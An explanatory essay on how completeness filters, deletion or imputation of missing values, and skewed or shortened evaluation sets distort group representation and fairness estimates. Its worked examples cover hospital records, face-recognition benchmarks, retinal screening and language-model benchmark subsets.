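A blood result appears in a hospital's database because the patient could get to the hospital and a doctor thought the test worth ordering. Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues note in *Equiflow* (2026) that poorer patients are more likely to use several hospitals, so each hospital holds only part of their record. Groups that face barriers to care also have fewer tests.

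Sicker patients tend to have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in poor health (class 4 on a standard scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A rule that requires plenty of data therefore favours people who are sick and people with good access to care. A group with worse health but less access could end up either over-represented or under-represented.

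In surveys, completeness also depends on whether people are willing and able to answer every question and give a blood sample. In *NHANES‐Derived Machine Learning Model for Early Identification of Frailty Risk in CKM*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict frailty from a national American health survey, and dropped 2,293 of 9,042 eligible people for missing data. Of those they dropped, 28.7 percent had not finished high school, compared with 14.7 percent of those they kept. The dropped group was also older, poorer and more often Black or Mexican American. Income relative to the poverty line was the model's most important predictor, so the deletions removed many of the people for whom that predictor mattered most.

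The reason for a missing entry cannot be determined from the blank itself. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, 29.7 percent of patients diagnosed with the condition under study had no recorded prescription for it. Health records alone cannot show whether these patients went untreated or their treatment was not recorded.

### Values missing at random and for a reason

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and 20 percent of each group have a disease. Developers delete the records of patients who lack a certain blood test. The table shows which patients remain under four patterns of missing tests.

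| Who lacks the test | Left from A | Left from B | B's share | Disease rate in A | Disease rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of everyone | 560 | 140 | 20.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of A, 50% of B | 640 | 100 | 13.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% of the ill, 50% of the healthy | 464 | 116 | 20.0% | 31% | 31% |
| As above, but 80% of the healthy in B | 464 | 68 | 12.8% | 31% | 53% |

Deleting records that lack the test amounts to random subsampling if everyone is equally likely to lack it. But if healthy members of group B are especially unlikely to have been tested, deletion reduces B's share of the data and makes the disease look far more common in B than in group A. A model trained on the remaining records could learn to treat membership of B as a sign of the disease, even though it is equally common in both groups.

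Statisticians call values *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to any characteristic of the person, as in the top row. The similar term *missing at random* is misleading, because it means that the chance of a gap depends only on things the dataset records, which can include a person's group. Deleting incomplete records can therefore remove half of one group and a fifth of another even when values are "missing at random".

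Values are *missing not at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, give the example of a test that doctors order when they suspect disease, so whether a result exists depends on what it would show. Developers can't confirm this pattern from the dataset because they would need the missing values to do so.

### "Complete data" filters on health records

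Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters to the records of nearly 12 million people. The records came from two American medical centres, Cedars-Sinai and Columbia University; All of Us, an American national research programme that recruits heavily from under-represented groups; and UK Biobank. Some filters require an address, a diagnosis or a prescription, and others require the record to span a minimum period. A few, such as age limits, have little to do with completeness. The researchers applied each filter separately, so the losses in the table are not cumulative.

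| Share of patients | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept: at least one diagnosis | 41% | 72% | 89% | 93% |
| Kept: address or postcode | 45% | 57% | 100% | 30% |
| Kept: record spans 1 year | 43% | 57% | 0.9% | 44% |
| Kept: record spans 6 years | 18% | 44% | 0.7% | 43% |
| Race unknown before filtering | 36% | 60% | 19% | 0.4% |

At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients, and the retention gap between white patients and every other racial group widened as the required period grew longer. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients had the highest removal rate of any known racial group under 18 filters, and Black patients usually had the second highest. In UK Biobank, Black participants had the highest removal rate, but the study includes only 3,552 of them, while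 Fry and colleagues found 8,066, so it probably classified many as "other".

The results for ethnicity are less consistent. Acitores Cortina and colleagues conclude that Hispanic patients had less complete data in every dataset, but they also report that 10 of the 19 filters at Columbia affected non-Hispanic patients most.

These counts show the direction of the gaps better than their size. With so many patients, the study's test would find a significant difference at Cedars-Sinai even if a filter kept 50 percent of white patients and 49 percent of Black patients, which would hardly change the composition. The study also can't distinguish patients who lack access to care from healthy patients who rarely need it.

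Acitores Cortina and colleagues are too generous in taking All of Us, whose racial make-up changed least, as proof that a dataset can be both diverse and complete. Requiring even one week of records removed 98 percent of its participants, and a dataset can shift in ways other than race. In a different analysis of All of Us, *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) found that 50.1 percent of people with complete data had a college degree, compared with 46.3 percent of the full sample. By the odds rule, graduates were about 1.16 times as likely as others to have complete data.

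### How patients of unknown race affect the result

Patients of unknown race lost the most data at both medical centres. This is unsurprising, since someone who visits once may leave before anybody asks about race or records much else. There are so many of these patients that they lower the overall retention rate. Almost every known group then appears to have above-average retention, including groups with lower retention than white patients.

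Suppose a filter at Cedars-Sinai keeps 45 percent of Black patients, 10 percent of patients of unknown race and 50 percent of everyone else. It keeps about 35 percent of patients overall, so Black patients' share of the whole dataset rises from 9.3 to 11.8 percent. Among patients whose race is known, their share falls from 14.4 to 13.2 percent. The same filter can therefore appear to favour or disadvantage Black patients, depending on whether the analyst counts patients of unknown race.

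Leaving out patients of unknown race gives a fairer comparison between the known groups, but the comparison may still be wrong. If Black patients are less likely to have their race recorded, many of the Black patients the filter removes are counted as unknown, and Black patients' true retention rate is lower than the published one.

### From 126,750 patients to 1,094

Equiflow is a free program that reports how a dataset's make-up changes each time researchers exclude people. Users supply the data at each step, whereas some other tools trace group shares through a pipeline's code. Ellen and colleagues demonstrated it on a hypothetical study of whether sepsis patients with high troponin, a blood protein that indicates heart damage, are more likely to die. The study uses records from intensive-care units at more than 200 American hospitals. It excludes patients with known heart disease, then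 those without sepsis, and then those with no troponin result.

| | All patients | No known heart disease | Sepsis | Troponin result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 |
| White | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| African American | 11.6% | 11.3% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Average age | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
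| Average severity score | 57.3 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 76.3 |

Restricting the study to sepsis removed most of the patients but barely changed the racial make-up. The troponin requirement kept 7.0 percent of white, 5.6 percent of African American, 3.0 percent of Asian and 1.7 percent of Hispanic sepsis patients, leaving only 11 Hispanic patients.

Ellen and colleagues link this shift to known disparities in testing. They cite an analysis of 37 million emergency visits in which the odds of a troponin test were about 8 percent lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. That gap is too small to explain why Hispanic sepsis patients were only about a quarter as likely as white ones to have a troponin result. Differences between hospitals may account for much of the rest, if those that recorded troponin treated few Hispanic patients.

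Requiring a test result can also distort the study's findings through *collider bias*. Doctors are more likely to order the test for patients who are very ill or who seem to have heart trouble. Among patients with a result, those who are less ill therefore tend to be the ones with suspected heart trouble, a link that doesn't exist among sepsis patients in general.

Equiflow measures each change with the *standardised mean difference* (SMD), which expresses it in standard deviations:

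**SMD = (new average − old average) ÷ √((new variance + old variance) ÷ 2)**

In the last step, average age rose by 4.5 years and the typical standard deviation was about 14.4 years, so the SMD was 0.31. For a group's share p, the average is p and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1 − p), so the rise in the white share from 78.0 to 85.3 percent gives an SMD of 0.19. Equiflow uses an extended version of the formula for all the racial categories together, which gave 0.2.

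Ellen and colleagues suggest that an SMD above 0.1 may be a meaningful change. Unlike a significance test, the SMD does not grow just because the dataset is large. But it can miss the loss of a very small group. If a group that makes up 0.4 percent of a dataset disappears entirely, the SMD for its share is only 0.09.

### Exclusions that change little

Requiring a test result changes a dataset's make-up less if nearly everyone has had the test. In a second demonstration, Ellen and colleagues kept only intensive-care patients who had a result for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and a stay of at least 12 hours. This removed 4,006 of 65,366 patients. No standardized mean difference (SMD) exceeded 0.03 for age, sex, insurance or deaths, though the researchers did not track race.

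A larger exclusion can also be harmless, at least on the characteristics that researchers check. Ferreira and Elvas (2026), in *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients*, used records of 23,122 patients at a Lisbon hospital. They deleted patients with no recorded ethnicity, about 20 percent of the total, and a few with no date of birth. The patients they kept had an average age of 67.2, compared with 66.5 for those they excluded. Men made up 52.9 percent of the kept group and 51.4 percent of the excluded group, and 19.6 and 21.1 percent respectively had abnormal heart rates. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in admitting departments.

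The published test statistic for age is far too small for a comparison of all 23,122 patients, and would fit a sample of around 1,250. In the full dataset, the differences in age and abnormal heart rates would probably have been statistically significant. They would still be small, with SMDs of about 0.04, so the main finding holds. But Ferreira and Elvas could not check whether the deletions changed the dataset's ethnic make-up, because most of the excluded patients had no recorded ethnicity.

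### Deleting rows or filling the gaps

The main alternative to deletion is *imputation*, which fills each gap with an estimate, such as the column's average. Everyone stays in the dataset, so its group composition does not change. Many systems in use also can't avoid imputation. A hospital, for example, can't refuse to assess a patient who lacks one test result.

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, a larger study of data cleaning. They used five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and first checked whether bad data was more common among disadvantaged groups, such as women or non-white people. Missing values were more common among the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. In an earlier version of the study, they found 17 columns in which the rate of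 missing values differed between groups, and the disadvantaged group had the higher rate in 14 of them.

Other problems did not follow this pattern. Results for *outliers* (extreme values) depended on the detection method, and suspected labelling errors were usually more common in the privileged group, so no group had consistently worse data. However, a program can identify every blank, while methods for detecting other errors may miss more of them in some groups than in others.

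The researchers then trained more than 26,000 models and measured fairness in two ways. *Equal opportunity* compares the share of deserving people in each group, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, whom the model approves. *Predictive parity* compares the share of approved people in each group who deserved it. The table shows how often imputing missing values, instead of deleting incomplete training rows, narrowed or widened the gap between groups.

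| Groups compared | Measure | Narrower gap | No significant change | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute, such as race | Equal opportunity | 14.8% | 48.1% | 37.0% |
| One attribute, such as race | Predictive parity | 30.6% | 47.2% | 22.2% |
| Two attributes, such as race and sex | Equal opportunity | 27.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Two attributes, such as race and sex | Predictive parity | 51.9% | 42.6% | 5.6% |

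In the single-attribute comparisons, imputation improved accuracy in 43.5 percent of cases and reduced it in 13 percent, but it widened the gap in equal opportunity more than twice as often as it narrowed it. In comparisons that combined attributes, such as Black women with white men, imputation improved both measures more often than it worsened them. The percentages come from many variations on a few datasets, so they don't predict how often imputation would help elsewhere.

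Among other kinds of cleaning, replacing outliers widened the equal-opportunity gap in 48.7 percent of single-attribute comparisons and narrowed it in 3.7 percent, whereas correcting suspected labelling errors narrowed it in 81 percent. At least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse in 37 of the 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure, so developers who test several methods can usually avoid the harm.

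An earlier study, *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021), favoured imputation. It examined 37 published pipelines by removing one step at a time and comparing the predictions. Some of the pipelines predicted which Titanic passengers survived, using a dataset in which 20.2 percent of rows are incomplete. Two that deleted those rows introduced bias between men and women, while two that imputed the missing values were fairer. This evidence is thin because it rests on four pipelines and 891 passengers.

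Other studies have mixed findings on whether imputing missing values is fairer than deleting incomplete records. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, nearly all the best combinations of accuracy and fairness came from imputed data. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which imputation was more accurate but less fair than deletion, so keeping people in the dataset evidently does not guarantee that a model's results will be fair to them.

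### How imputation can go wrong

*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) proves that no single method of imputation is fair for every prediction task. One problem is that the imputed values may be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose 900 tested patients from group A have an average blood pressure of 140, and 100 from group B have an average of 120. The overall average is 138. If untested patients resemble tested ones from their own group, filling every gap with 138 is 2 points too low for the average patient in A and 18 points too high for the average patient in B.

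Developers often fill in missing values with each group's own average for the sake of fairness, but *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) shows that this can make the estimates worse for the group it is meant to protect. Suppose doctors test members of B only when they look very ill, so that the 100 tested patients average 160 while the untested ones still average 120. The group average is then 40 points too high for the untested patients, whereas the overall average, 142, is only 22 points too high.

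Filling gaps with a single value can also reveal which records were incomplete. If thousands of patients have a blood pressure of exactly 138, a flexible model can learn that this number means "not tested" and use it to make predictions. Guha and colleagues found that for columns of categories, such as occupation, marking gaps with a special value improved fairness more often than filling in the most common category. In one of their datasets, occupation was blank for people under 18, so the gap carried information about age.

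Kavaklı and Tek predicted dementia in UK Biobank, where gaps in the data were themselves associated with later dementia. A model that relied on these gaps might fail in a clinic that orders tests for different reasons, so they filled each gap with a value drawn at random from the other participants, which hides who lacked a measurement. Their model predicted dementia slightly better than earlier risk scores, but they used the same imputation for every score, so the comparison does not show whether random filling helped.

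Random filling can also distort the data on small groups. The draws did not account for ethnicity, and nearly all of UK Biobank's participants are white, so a gap in a Bangladeshi participant's record would almost always be filled with a white participant's value. The dataset would contain as many Bangladeshi participants as before, but some of the data recorded for them would come from other people.

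## Evaluation sets that differ from the people a system serves

Suppose a system answers 95 percent of requests correctly for one group of users and 70 percent for a second group, which sends 20 percent of the requests. The system then answers 90 percent of all requests correctly (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). If only 5 percent of the test items come from the second group, it scores 93.75 percent on the test (0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70).

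With two groups, the error is the difference in accuracy between them multiplied by the difference between the second group's share of the test and its share of the people served, here 25 points × 0.15. A skewed test therefore gives the right score if the system works equally well for both groups, and too low a score if the group with worse results is over-represented. If half its items came from each group, the same test would give a score of 82.5 percent.

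A skewed test can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. In this table, Model 2 is slightly worse for the larger group and much better for the smaller one. All figures are percentages.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score on the skewed test | Accuracy for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 70 | 93.75 | 90.0 |
| Model 2 | 93 | 85 | 92.6 | 91.4 |

### The general rule for the error

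The same reasoning works without dividing people into groups. We can take a pool of requests that matches real use and record whether the selection process keeps each request for the test and whether the system answers it correctly. The test score is the share of the pool that is both kept and answered correctly, divided by the share that is kept.

If selection had nothing to do with correctness, the share that is both would equal the selection rate times the overall accuracy. The amount by which it differs from that product is the *covariance* of selection and correctness. It follows that:

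**test score − accuracy for all users = covariance of selection and correctness ÷ selection rate**

In the first example, suppose the pool has 10,000 requests and the test keeps 4,750 of the larger group's 8,000 and 250 of the smaller group's 2,000, a selection rate of 50 percent. The system answers 4,687.5 of the kept requests correctly on average, or 46.875 percent of the pool. If selection were unrelated to correctness, this figure would be 0.5 × 90, or 45 percent. The covariance is the difference, 1.875 points, and dividing it by the selection rate of 0.5 gives the error of 3.75 points.

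The formula does not include the size of the test set, so if developers collect ten times as many items through the same filter, their estimate becomes more precise but its bias does not change.

A weak correlation between whether an example is selected and whether the system gets it right affects the score more when fewer examples are kept. If the system's accuracy on the whole pool is 90 percent and the correlation is 0.02, keeping half of the pool raises the score by 0.6 points, while keeping 1 percent raises it by 6 points.

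Matching the test's group shares to those of the users removes only the part of the covariance that comes from those shares. Suppose the test does take 20 percent of its items from the smaller group, but half of this group's photographs are clear and half are dim. The system is right on 90 percent of the clear ones and 50 percent of the dim ones, so its accuracy for the group is 70 percent. If a quality check keeps three clear photographs for each dim one, the group's test score rises to 80 percent and the overall score rises from 90 to 92 percent. Comparing the test's demographic make-up with that of the users would not reveal this error.

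### Test splits that inherit the filter

Developers often filter a dataset and then set aside a random part of it for evaluation. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and a rule excludes the 2,000 who lack a certain blood test. A model is right for 90 percent of the patients who have had the test and would be right for 60 percent of the others. Its accuracy is 90 percent on an evaluation set drawn from the remaining 8,000, but would be 84 percent if the hospital used it on all 10,000.

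Testing each model on its own filtered data can make a harmful filter look helpful. If a stricter rule keeps only patients with very full records, whose outcomes are easier to predict, the score may rise to 93 percent even though the model has become worse for patients in general. Similarly, a language filter that removes pages mixing English and Japanese also removes them from the held-out data, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles them.

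Developers can address this by splitting the data first, filtering only the training part, and testing every version of the model on the same unfiltered items. They still have to check for duplicates across the split, because copies of training items in the test set would inflate the score, and they can reasonably remove items that the system would never receive in use. They also need to decide how to score a patient with no blood result, for example by imputing the value or by counting "no prediction" as a separate outcome. The "unfiltered" pool may already have lost people before the developers received it.

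A chest X-ray competition shows the value of a test set that does not come from the training data. Teams built models to rate the severity of COVID-19 in the lungs from 0 to 24. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared the nine final models across groups of patients. The training set contained every suitable scan then available in a public archive, from 1,198 patients. For the test set, the organisers used unpublished scans from 814 patients, chosen to roughly match the demographics of COVID cases in the United States.

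Black patients made up 8 percent of the training set and 17 percent of the test set, and people under 30 made up about 8 and 18 percent. These were two of the groups that the models served worst. Seven of the nine models had notably lower *sensitivity* (the share of moderate or severe cases they detect) for Black patients, and seven did for the youngest patients. A test set of the same size split from the training data would have had about 65 Black patients instead of 137, so it would have measured the gap for them less precisely. It would also have had sicker patients, because only 45 percent of the training cases were mild or clear, compared with 66 percent of the test cases.

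### How uncertain a small group's score is

A group that makes up 2 percent of a 500-item test has 10 items. If the system gets eight right, the group's score is 80 percent, with a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of:

**standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of items) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10) ≈ 13 points**

The table shows how many items are needed for a more precise estimate. The plausible range is a 95 percent confidence interval, and the last column gives the total test size if the group makes up 2 percent of the items.

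| Items from the group | Standard error at 80% | Plausible range | Size of whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 49–94% | 500 |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 67–89% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 71–87% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 76–84% | 20,000 |

A large drop in the group's accuracy can be hard to detect in the overall score. If the group's accuracy fell from 80 to 40 percent, the score on the whole test would drop by 0.8 points, less than its standard error of about 1.3 points when overall accuracy is near 90 percent. These calculations also assume that the items are independent, but ten photographs of three people provide less information about a group than photographs of ten people.

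The X-ray test set had two American Indian or Alaska Native patients and three Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. Drukker and colleagues left both groups out of their bias analysis, which was sensible because one misread scan would have changed a group's score by a third or a half. But the set roughly matched the reference population, so skewed sampling did not cause the lack of evidence about these groups. At the same proportions, a test set would need about 40,000 patients to include 100 from the smaller group.

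Performance was hard to measure even in the groups that remained. The test set had 33 patients aged 85 or over. If about a third of them had moderate or severe disease, as in the whole set, each model's sensitivity for this group would be based on about 11 people and have a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. The study counted a difference in sensitivity of more than 10 points as bias, so chance alone could make a fair model look biased or hide bias in an unfair one. Under a stricter standard, which required the whole confidence interval to lie within the limits, Drukker and colleagues could generally rule out bias only in the comparisons by ethnicity and by combined race and ethnicity.

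Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, since some will differ by chance. The study compared 12 groups with a reference group for each of nine models, without correcting for the number of comparisons. On its main measure, agreement with radiologists' ratings, 15 of the 108 differences were statistically significant, whereas chance would produce about five. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, and those that recur across models are the most convincing. Eight of the nine models agreed less well with the radiologists for patients aged 75 to 84, 85 or over, or both.

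The results also depended on the measure. The winning model had no significant gaps in agreement but put three groups at a disadvantage in sensitivity. The runner-up had no significant gaps in sensitivity and one in agreement.

### Face benchmarks and the Gender Shades audit

Many collections of face photographs began with a *face detector*, a program that finds faces in pictures from the web. The developers of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), for years the standard test of face recognition, used an early detector called Viola-Jones, according to *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020). Faces that the detector missed could not be included in the test.

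Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of lighter-skinned faces and 90 percent of darker-skinned ones, and a recognition program identifies 97 percent of the detected faces in both groups. If the test set includes only detected faces, the test score is 97 percent for each group. But a product that uses the same detector would work for 96 percent of lighter-skinned people and 87 percent of darker-skinned people.

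*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that LFW was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. One recognition system had scored 97.35 percent on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. If all the errors had involved people who were not white, the error rate for those people would have been about 16 percent. This is only a rough upper limit, because the test compares pairs of photographs, but it shows that a system can score above 97 percent overall and still have a much higher error rate for a smaller group.

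The skew also had causes other than detectors. To limit bias, the makers of a later benchmark, IJB-A, avoided using a detector. They also tried to include people from many parts of the world. Buolamwini and Gebru still found that 79.6 percent of its subjects had lighter skin. All of the benchmark's subjects were public figures, so the choice of whom to photograph may have mattered more than the software.

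Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Of these people, 46.4 percent had darker skin. They then used three companies' programs to classify each person's gender. The highest error rate among the three programs was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

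Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of IJB-A and 21.3 percent of the new test. An error rate of 34.7 percent for this group would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate on a test with IJB-A's make-up, and 7.4 points on the new test. The new test's portraits were well lit and showed people facing the camera, so error rates on everyday photographs could well be higher.

Those results describe software from 2017, and the test itself is no longer available because European privacy law now protects many of the portraits, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's page *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The group has released the companies' original results instead. Newer tests include FairFace and FACET, which Slyman and colleagues used to study deduplication. *FACET* (2023) also has labels for lighting and for whether part of the person is hidden, so testers can check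 whether a gap between groups remains among equally clear pictures.

The newer collections still have too few dark-skinned people. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to label the people in several face datasets on a ten-tone scale. FACET and FairFace had a reasonable number of people with tones 3 to 5, but no dataset had many with the darker tones, 6 to 10, and the lightest tone was scarce too. The paper compares the datasets with an ideal of 10 percent for each tone, which matches no particular country, and its labels are a model's predictions. But if a dataset has very few people with the darkest tones, a system's scores for them will be too uncertain, whatever the reference population.

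Studies of bias can exclude people in the same way as the systems they examine. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) compared how programs rate the quality of photographs of different groups, but first discarded every image in which a detector found no face. If the detector fails more often on some groups, the study excluded their worst photographs before testing whether their photographs get worse ratings.

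### Eye photographs that a system refuses to read

Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. An early validation in Thailand used 25,326 photographs, all *gradable*, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis. The system does not analyze photographs below a quality threshold, so its performance in a clinic also depends on how many it rejects.

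Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in use and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the clinics, with their limited resources, struggled to produce images that met the quality threshold. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in Thailand at between 8 and 39 percent of images and mentions poor lighting as one of the difficulties. If the system correctly reads 95 percent of the photographs it accepts, it correctly reads 87 percent of all photographs when it rejects 8 percent of them, but only 58 percent when it rejects 39 percent.

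Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but it can mean another trip for the patient and more work for specialists. An accuracy score based only on gradable images includes neither. A later trial of a deep-learning system in Thailand's national screening programme came closer to measuring the whole service. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients and counted ungradable images among the reasons for referral. The programme referred 31.5 percent of the patients, and the system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7 percent.

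People can often read photographs that software rejects. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the system rejected images from 20.9 percent of 4,537 patients as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1 percent. The graders could therefore read photographs from at least 351 patients whose images the system rejected. A test that includes only images the system accepts leaves these patients out.

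The Thai figures are not broken down by group, but other evidence suggests that quality checks can remove some groups' images more often than others'. *Retinograd-AI* describes a program that checks a different kind of retinal image, from patients with inherited eye diseases. On average, the program passed 80.2 percent of a white patient's images and 67.7 percent of an Asian or mixed patient's, a retention ratio of 0.84. It passed 39.0 percent of images from children under 15 and 82.5 percent from people aged 30 to 50.

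Some of the ethnic difference may come from the diseases themselves, because the pass rate ranged from 27.1 to 93.1 percent depending on the faulty gene. In diabetic screening, age is a more likely cause of unequal rejection. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews six studies in which cataracts or similar clouding of the eye made photographs harder to read, and cataracts mostly affect older people.

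### Shortened benchmarks

Testing large models has become expensive, so researchers now use small subsets of benchmarks instead of the full sets. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of a benchmark for computer-using agents costs about $4,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For another such benchmark, the researchers chose 50 of the 295 tasks and cut the running time by 85 percent.

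Many of these methods start from the answers that earlier models gave. *tinyBenchmarks*, one of the best known, uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and clinical tests. It describes each model by an ability and each question by a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))**

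A program estimates these values from the earlier models' answers, groups questions with similar values, and keeps one representative question from each group. The program can then use a new model's answers to those questions to estimate its score on the full benchmark.

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) selects questions without needing earlier answers. It runs the questions through one model, records which of the model's artificial neurons contribute most to each answer, and repeatedly adds the question that brings in the most neurons not yet covered. With 100 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, the resulting ranking of 17 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking. The paper calls the method fair in the sense that it selects questions without looking at the models' scores, but does not test fairness between groups of people.

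Researchers usually judge these methods by whether they preserve models' scores or rankings. A method can do either without preserving the results for each group. Suppose three models score 95, 90 and 85 percent on items from a larger group and 75, 70 and 65 percent on items from a smaller one. Deleting every item from the smaller group leaves the ranking unchanged but hides each model's 20-point gap. A method that estimates the missing scores from earlier models' results could estimate the gap accurately for a typical model, but might miss a model that performs unusually badly for the smaller group.

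A small part of a benchmark can be enough to preserve its ranking of models. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) found that one of MMLU's 58 component datasets reproduced the models' overall standing with a correlation of at least 0.95. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) reached the same correlation with five of 112 datasets for classifying time series. Random selection often works almost as well. In the EffiEval experiment, 100 random MMLU questions gave a correlation of 0.96. But if 2 percent of a benchmark's items came from one group, a random 100 would include two of them on average, and none about 13 percent of the time.

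*Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) tested whether shortened benchmarks preserve results for parts of a benchmark. Liu, Liu and colleagues sorted the questions in eight multilingual benchmarks by the skill each one requires, using up to 35 categories, and found each model's three weakest skills. A random 10 percent of the questions produced a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, but identified only 41 percent of those weakest skills. tinyBenchmarks had the highest ranking correlation, at 0.96, but still missed about one of the three skills for each model.

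Their own method first reserves at least one question for each skill, if the budget allows. It then divides the rest in proportion to the square root of each category's size, so a category with 100 questions gets a third as many as one with 900, rather than a ninth. With 10 percent of the questions, it found the weakest skills 9 percentage points more often than the best rival method. Its ranking correlation was about 0.02 lower than the best, which is a small loss for developers who want to know where a model fails.

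These categories are skills, not groups of people, and a program assigned them with 80 to 87.5 percent accuracy on human-labelled samples. Liu and colleagues also report that their method best preserved results by language, which is closer to a demographic comparison. There appears to be no published test of whether shortened benchmarks preserve results for demographic groups. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers validate content-based selection methods by comparing the subset's score, score distribution or agreement with a judge to that of the full benchmark.

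*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 language models on the same questions in translation. Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, although Swahili was a consistent exception. Discrimination, or how well a question separates good models from bad ones, hardly carried over, with an average correlation between languages of about 0.1. A question that discriminates well in English may therefore be of little use in Swahili. On the translated version of MMLU, subsets chosen by difficulty alone preserved the ranking of new models perfectly in the median case, while those chosen with a fuller statistical model, which also allowed for guessing, had a correlation of only 0.69.

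Developers can keep each group represented in a smaller test set by choosing items from every group. For *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, researchers cut 350 tasks to 80 by taking 10 from each of eight groups of programming languages. Within each group, they chose tasks that kept earlier systems' scores close to their scores on the group's full set. The same design would work for groups of people if the items were labelled by group. But with only 10 items per group, each answer moves a group's score by 10 percentage points, so a new system's score for any one group would be very rough.

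Scores from a subset can look as reliable as scores from a full test when both appear in the same table. In *ChartAct*, a benchmark about interactive charts, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,440 questions and three expensive ones on a subset of 300, marking the three with an asterisk. They also broke down the scores by chart type. GPT-5.5 scored 43.2 percent on heatmaps, and the published figures fit a subset with 22 heatmap questions, each asked in two page layouts, so the standard error of that score is at least 7 points.

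### Tests built from user logs

Developers of a chatbot can take test prompts from its logs instead of writing them. These prompts come from the people who use the system, but they may no longer represent those people after the heavy cleaning that logs need. Developers may remove prompts that contain personal details, are offensive, repeat one another or are not in a supported language, and then keep those that a model rates as clear and challenging.

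Developers also apply these kinds of filter to training data, and the filters can skew a test in the same ways. At the removal rates that Dodge and colleagues measured for C4's blocklist, a log with 10 percent of its prompts in African American Language (AAL) and the rest in White-aligned English would have 6.4 percent in AAL after filtering. Prompts are shorter than web pages and would trigger a blocklist less often, so the real effect might be smaller.

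The filters may also favour easy cases within each group. If developers used a similar blocklist on the model's training text, the test would leave out the prompts the model is likely to handle worst, because similar text was also removed from its training data. The group's score would then be too high, as in the example with clear and dim photographs. Keeping only challenging prompts lowers scores, but not necessarily by the same amount for every group. A rule that requires clear wording may remove more prompts from people writing in their second language.

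Before any filtering, developers have to decide whether the test should represent prompts or people. If 10 percent of users send 81 prompts each and everyone else sends one, they account for 90 percent of the log. A random sample of prompts measures how often the system gives a good answer, but it is a poor measure of most users' experience. Sampling one prompt from each user would correct this. Neither sample includes people who stopped using the chatbot because it did not understand them, or who never started. Developers who hope to reach those people need prompts from outside the logs.

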